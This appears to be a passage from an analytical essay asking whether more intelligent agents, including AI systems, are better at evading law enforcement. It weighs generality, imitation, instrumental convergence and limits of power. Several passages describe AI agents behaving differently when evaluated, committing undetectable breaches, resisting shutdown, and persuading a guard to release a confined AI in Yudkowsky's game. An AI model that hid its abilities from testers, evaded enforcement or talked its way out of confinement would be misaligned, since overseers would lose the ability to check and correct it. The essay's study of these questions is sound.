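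In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, treats general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. This definition also leaves open whether greater intelligence necessarily means a greater ability to evade rules and law enforcement. Even if evasion is one of those domains, enforcers can often keep an offender short of time and information.

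### The argument from generality

1. Evading enforcement takes planning, learning, memory and predicting what other people will do.
2. General intelligence improves all of these.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, a more generally intelligent agent is better at evading enforcement.

This is a good reason to expect a link in most cases. But the link would be necessary only if evasion depended on intelligence alone, and it plainly doesn't. Suppose an offender needs both a good plan and the nerve to stay calm when police question him. A clever but anxious offender has a 90% chance of getting the plan right and a 50% chance of staying calm, so he escapes 45% of the time. A duller, calmer one, with chances of 60% and 80%, escapes 48% of the time. Intelligence still helped the anxious offender, who would have escaped only 30% of the time with the duller man's planning. The example therefore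 refutes the claim that more intelligent people are always better at evasion, but not the claim that intelligence helps when all else is equal.

Skill at tests may also not carry over to the real activity. In slides published by the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. He also distinguishes what a system can do from how reliably it does it. Reliability matters a great deal in evasion because a single mistake can be enough for an investigator to catch someone. A person who gets each detail right 99% of the time will carry out a scheme with 100 details without a mistake only 37% of the time. A less careful person who gets each detail right 97% of the time will carry out a scheme with ten details without a mistake 74% of the time.

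### The imitation argument

The careful offender in that example could have chosen the simpler scheme, and would then have avoided mistakes 90% of the time. This suggests a more ambitious argument for the link:

1. In the same situation, a more able agent can do anything that a less able agent can do.
2. Enforcers respond to the same conduct in the same way, whoever is responsible for it.
3. Therefore the more able agent's best chance of escape is at least as good as the less able agent's.

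*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how an AI catastrophe might happen, contains a formal result that supports this reasoning. It concerns an agent that gains extra options, for example by acquiring resources:

if Π₁ ⊆ Π₂, then sup V(π | h) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π | h) over Π₁

Here Π₁ and Π₂ are sets of policies, or plans of action, and Π₂ contains everything in Π₁. V(π | h) is the value an agent can expect from policy π given the history h. "Sup" (supremum) is roughly the best value available. The result holds for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is at least as tall as the tallest person on any one of its streets. For evasion, V is the chance of escape, and Π₁ and Π₂ are the policies available to the less able and the more able agent, respectively.

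The result holds only if the environment, the objective and the history stay the same, and if the old options keep their value and take no extra resources to use. It also supports only the weak claim that the agent with more options does at least as well as the other, because the two tie if the extra options are no better than the old ones.

Even with the same options, an agent may not choose the best one. A clever offender who is proud of his 100-step scheme may use it instead of a simpler one. A defender of the link could reply that choosing badly shows a lack of intelligence, but if every failure counts as such, the argument again defines intelligence as success.

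Sometimes no amount of intelligence would identify the best option. Suppose a fugitive comes to a fork in the road and the police are waiting on one side, with nothing to show which. A man who always turns left out of habit will escape if they are on the right. The most intelligent person in the world could turn left too, but she would have no way of knowing that she should. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the path to superintelligence, uses a theoretical agent called AIXI to mark the upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI achieves the best average result over all the environments it considers possible, but not necessarily the best result in each, so it could do worse than the man who always turns left.

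Intelligence can also take options away. A courier who has no idea what is in a parcel can't give it away under questioning, but one who has worked it out can. Real ignorance may even be a legal defence. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the American Supreme Court ruled that people who honestly misunderstand their duties under tax law aren't guilty of wilful tax evasion, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. A tax expert could claim to have misunderstood, but a jury would be less likely to believe it. (A second jury didn't believe Cheek either, and he was an airline pilot.)

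Finally, enforcers may not treat the two agents alike. An employer who knows that one bookkeeper could defeat the usual checks may check her work more often. In the inspection game, enforcers inspected everyone more when everyone became better at concealment, but here they single out one person:

| | Less able agent | More able agent, same scrutiny | More able agent, closer scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
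| Chance of an inspection | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that an inspection finds the breach | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of discovery | 10% | 4% | 12% |

Under closer scrutiny, the more able agent does worse than the less able one. Copying the less able agent wouldn't help her, because if she hid the breach only that well, her chance of discovery would be 60% × 50%, or 30%. Known ability can therefore be a handicap, so even the weak claim is false as a universal rule.

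She could try to hide her ability so that the employer treats her like anyone else. That is difficult for a person with professional qualifications, or for an AI model whose developer tests it before release. It may still be possible for a model, though. Kolt notes that AI agents can often tell when somebody is evaluating them and then behave differently.

The bookkeeper example doesn't refute the all-else-equal version if "the same enforcer" means one who gives both agents the same attention. But holding attention fixed leaves out one effect of being known to be clever, just as comparing people with equal wealth leaves out the money their intelligence brought them.

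### Breaches that humans can't detect

Kolt's suggestion about hidden violations relies on a large gap between the agent and the people enforcing the law:

1. A superintelligent agent generally outperforms humans at mental tasks.
2. Discovering a hidden breach is a mental task.
3. Therefore a superintelligent agent could commit breaches that humans can't readily detect.

Kolt also quotes a thought experiment by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI system all the world's laws and financial information and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, some so far beyond human comprehension that nobody will ever realise it is using them. This is mainly an example of avoidance, but a system told to ignore the law could presumably find ways to break it unnoticed.

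People can notice things they don't understand, however. A casino may not know how a player is cheating but still see that he wins too often, and ban him. An accountant can find that £2 million is missing without knowing where it went. So a breach that people can't understand goes unnoticed only if its effects are also hard to see. That is more likely for insider trading, where the loss is spread among thousands of other investors, than for emptying one person's bank account.

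Humans also don't have to detect violations alone. Kolt discusses "scalable oversight", in which advanced AI systems check whether other AI systems obey the law. He doesn't think this is easy or free of risk, but he points out that developers have been using AI systems to test other AI systems for several years. If enforcers have such help, the chance of escape depends mainly on the gap between the offending agent and the enforcers' best tools. Similarly, a chess player with a 200-point rating lead can expect to take about 76% of the points, whether the ratings are 1,400 and 1,200 or 2,800 and 2,600. If evasion is like chess, equal improvements on both sides don't change the chance of escape.

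Kolt raises a historical objection to his own worries. Corporations and governments can do far more than any individual, and the law has had to deal with them for centuries, with results he describes as mixed. An organisation with superhuman abilities is evidently not beyond the reach of the law, though it isn't easy to control.

Discovery might not lead to a penalty. Kolt thinks it may become impossible in practice to disable an agent more capable than humans, and he doubts that the threat of punishment would deter one whose motives are unlike ours. But if people keep control of the computers an agent runs on, it may be unable to stop them from switching it off, however intelligent it is.

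It follows that an agent far more intelligent than its enforcers could escape, given enough access. This supports the all-else-equal version of the claim for very large differences in intelligence. It doesn't show that every small increase helps, or that a burglar with an IQ of 115 is better at evading the police than one with an IQ of 100.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) often come up in these arguments. Both are about what intelligent agents want, and neither shows that the agents will get it.

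According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant agent might want to cure diseases, obey every law or count blades of grass. Carlsmith stresses the words "in principle", because intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice.

If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent AI system will be too wise to break the law, or that it will want to break it. So the observed version of the claim isn't necessarily true. There could be a world in which all the most intelligent agents obeyed the law and never evaded anything.

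The instrumental convergence thesis is about means. Bostrom, building on work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argued that certain intermediate goals would help an agent pursue almost any final goal:

- staying in existence
- keeping its present final goals
- improving its own mental abilities
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

An enforcer might shut an agent down, alter its goals or confiscate its resources, so an agent with almost any goal could have a reason to evade enforcement. A more intelligent agent would be more likely to recognize this reason, but having a reason to evade enforcement doesn't make an agent able to do it.

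Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as a claim about how advanced AI systems are likely to behave, not as a logical truth. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, during storms, wrongly sends power to only one town. It does harm, but it doesn't try to seize more computers or resist the people who remove it from that job. He thinks designers might be able to build a system that plans well but never considers such steps, although he expects this to be tricky.

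In one of his examples, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, so the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. Nobody had rewarded either team for collecting objects, so this is some evidence for instrumental convergence. But besides their own skill, the hiders' success depended on reaching the ramp in time and on what the seekers had learned so far.

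Motives can also change how often an agent escapes when it tries. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people will detect and stop. Suppose two agents each have 20 opportunities to break a rule, ten with a 90% chance of escape and ten with a 30% chance. An agent that takes all of them can expect to escape 12 times, or 60% of the time. An agent that recognises and avoids the risky ones can expect to escape nine times out of ten. The second agent has a higher escape rate even though it is no better at hiding, and it gets away with fewer breaches in total.

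### Intelligence is not power

Critics of the link often accept that intelligence is useful but deny that it amounts to power. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and argue that humans owe much of their own power to tools. Applied to evasion, the argument goes like this:

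1. Escaping a penalty takes power over events, and not only good thinking.
2. Power depends on tools, money and access, which other people can often withhold.
3. Therefore an agent can become more intelligent without becoming better able to escape.

Some of Carlsmith's remarks support this, although he is much more worried about advanced AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are. People sometimes say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human with no education or equipment might well do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

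He also distinguishes between seeking power and getting it. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the agent's ability. How much money an AI system can obtain depends on where it starts and whom it competes with. Developing a new technology may take laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and work on that scale is hard to hide. By the time such systems exist, the people defending against them will probably have better tools too. Carlsmith warns against assuming that an agent that is better than humans can do anything physically possible.

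### Time, access and unpredictability

Thinking faster doesn't speed up the rest of the world, so a prisoner who thinks a thousand times faster than her lawyer still has to wait for her court date. *From AGI to ASI* lists the pace of the outside world among the limits on even the most advanced AI, along with the time, energy and materials needed to build things.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to study delays of this kind. It runs six scenarios 100 times each, with agents at five levels of intelligence, and measures how long an agent takes to make every capability improvement it can discover. In the easiest scenario, the superintelligent agent was only about twice as fast as the baseline agent, despite the gap in intelligence, because there were few dead ends to slow the baseline agent down. Agents at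 the highest level were only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as superintelligent ones.

Requirements to get authorisation slowed the most intelligent agents disproportionately. Suppose an ordinary agent needs 100 days for a project, mostly because of dead ends, and a superintelligent one needs 10. If both must also wait 30 days for permission, the totals are 130 and 40 days, so the superintelligent agent is 3.25 times as fast instead of 10 times.

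The simulation measures speed of improvement, though, not success at evasion. A waiting period slows an agent only if the agent has to wait, and the dispute is about whether a highly intelligent agent could avoid waiting.

Access may also come slowly. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and the spread of that tool to law firms everywhere is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion takes far longer than invention where mistakes are dangerous. A model that could hide a company's income can't do so until somebody lets it handle the company's accounts.

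*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The reply has a point about evasion. Slow adoption delays most agents' access to anything important, but it doesn't limit what they could do once they have it, and a single agent with the right access may be enough to cause trouble.

There are also events that nobody can predict well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess and coding, but that noisy data about chaotic processes can provide only limited insight, however much computing power an AI system has. In a chaotic process, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, treats this as a formal limit on any agent that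 follows an algorithm, and argues that no such agent can always verify how far ahead it can predict.

In a chaotic system, even a large gain in measurement precision extends a forecast only a little. Suppose errors in a forecast double every day and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more days, and so does the next thousandfold improvement. A plan may depend on whether a neighbour happens to look out of the window three weeks from now, which even an extraordinary intelligence may be unable to predict.

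But the plan may not need to depend on the neighbour. An intelligent agent can prepare for several outcomes without predicting which one will occur. *From AGI to ASI* also notes that formal limits on computation often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well in practice. Unpredictability also affects enforcers and less intelligent agents. These limits can reduce a more intelligent agent's advantage, perhaps to nothing, but they don't in general give the advantage to the less intelligent one.

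### Institutions as collective intelligence

A tax evader faces a whole institution, not just one inspector. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's concept of the "collective brain", the idea that humans are capable of so much because they learn from one another and build up knowledge over generations, rather than because each mind is so powerful. Bakshi argues that even an individual's intelligence depends on institutions and on what others have passed on.

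Carlsmith points out that an AI system could far outperform the best individual human worker and still not outperform the best groups of humans equipped with the best technology. So comparing an AI system with a single detective may greatly overstate its chance of escape.

Offenders can form groups too, and Carlsmith suggests that copies of an AI system might coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of humans do. An institution can also be less effective than the people in it, for example when one office has a suspect's name, another has his bank records, and nobody connects the two. The collective-brain argument therefore shows that the agent's opponent may be more capable than any one person, but not that the opponent will always win.

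### Using intelligence to get resources

The best reply to the argument about power is that an agent can use intelligence to gain power. A clever agent can earn money, make friends and learn to use tools. It may not even need a body. Kolt notes that several websites already let AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world.

The reply is convincing for most agents, because most have some resources to start with. It fails for an agent with none, because even if she could double her resources every month, a 4,096-fold increase over a year, she would still have none.

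More resources don't always help. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a philosophical study of instrumental convergence, says it takes quite a bit of idealisation to assume that money, energy or computing power makes an agent better at achieving its ends, whatever they are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that acquiring resources can take time or provoke a response. For example, a tax evader who buys a yacht may attract the attention of the tax office.

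This reply supports the observed version of the claim more than the all-else-equal version, because more intelligent people might be no better at evasion than less intelligent people who are equally rich.

### Two test cases

The most intelligent person in the world couldn't break a rule against leaving her cell if she were alone there with no tools, visitors or means of sending a message, and a guard watched her constantly. A less intelligent prisoner in the same cell would also have no chance of escape. This case refutes the strict claim that more intelligence always brings more ability to evade, even when everything else is equal. It doesn't refute the weak claim, because her intelligence doesn't make her less able to escape.

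A defender might say that she could talk the guard into letting her out. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing a text-chat game in which he played a confined AI system and another person played its guard. By his own account, he persuaded the guard to release him in three of five games. This is weak evidence about real guards, because the players kept the conversations secret and the guards knew it was a game, but it suggests that a prisoner who can talk to someone has a means of action. Persuasion wouldn't help her, though, if we replaced the guard with a locked door and a timer, just as a program replaced the payroll clerk in the salary example.

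Suppose a man of well below average intelligence steals a bicycle, leaves his fingerprints on the rack and rides home past a camera. He escapes because the police have decided not to investigate bicycle thefts. A genius who stole the bicycle would escape too, but no more surely, so evasion doesn't always take intelligence. The man is also better placed to escape than the brilliant prisoner, so an agent's position can outweigh any difference in intelligence.

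If the ability to evade means that someone would still escape when the police did investigate, then the thief was lucky rather than able. We could then measure ability as the average chance of escape across different enforcers. Suppose that nobody investigates in 60% of cases, escape is impossible in 10%, and in the other 30% a dull offender escapes 70% of the time and a clever one 80%. Their overall chances of escape are 81% and 84%. The clever offender is ahead only because of the cases in which skill can make a difference, and the size of the lead depends on how common those cases are.

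No version of the claim is necessarily true without extra conditions. The weak form of the all-else-equal version comes closest. It says that a more able agent has at least as good a chance of escape as a less able one if it has the same options, chooses among them at least as well, and enforcers treat both the same. The table shows the result for each version.

| Argument | Universal version | All-else-equal version | Observed version |
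|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | True only if "more intelligent" means at least as good at everything | Same problem | No support |
| Generality | No support | Supported as a tendency | Some support, if intelligent agents try as often |
| Imitation | Fails when ability attracts scrutiny | Supported in its weak form, under the conditions above | No direct support |
| Breaches humans can't detect | No support | Supported when the agent is far ahead of its enforcers | No support, because the agent may not try |
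| Orthogonality and instrumental convergence | No bearing | No bearing | Possible, but not necessary |
| Intelligence is not power | Refuted | Survives, though the advantage may be zero | Survives if intelligent agents gain more resources |
| Time and unpredictability | Strict form refuted | Survives with a smaller advantage | Survives, but only data can settle it |
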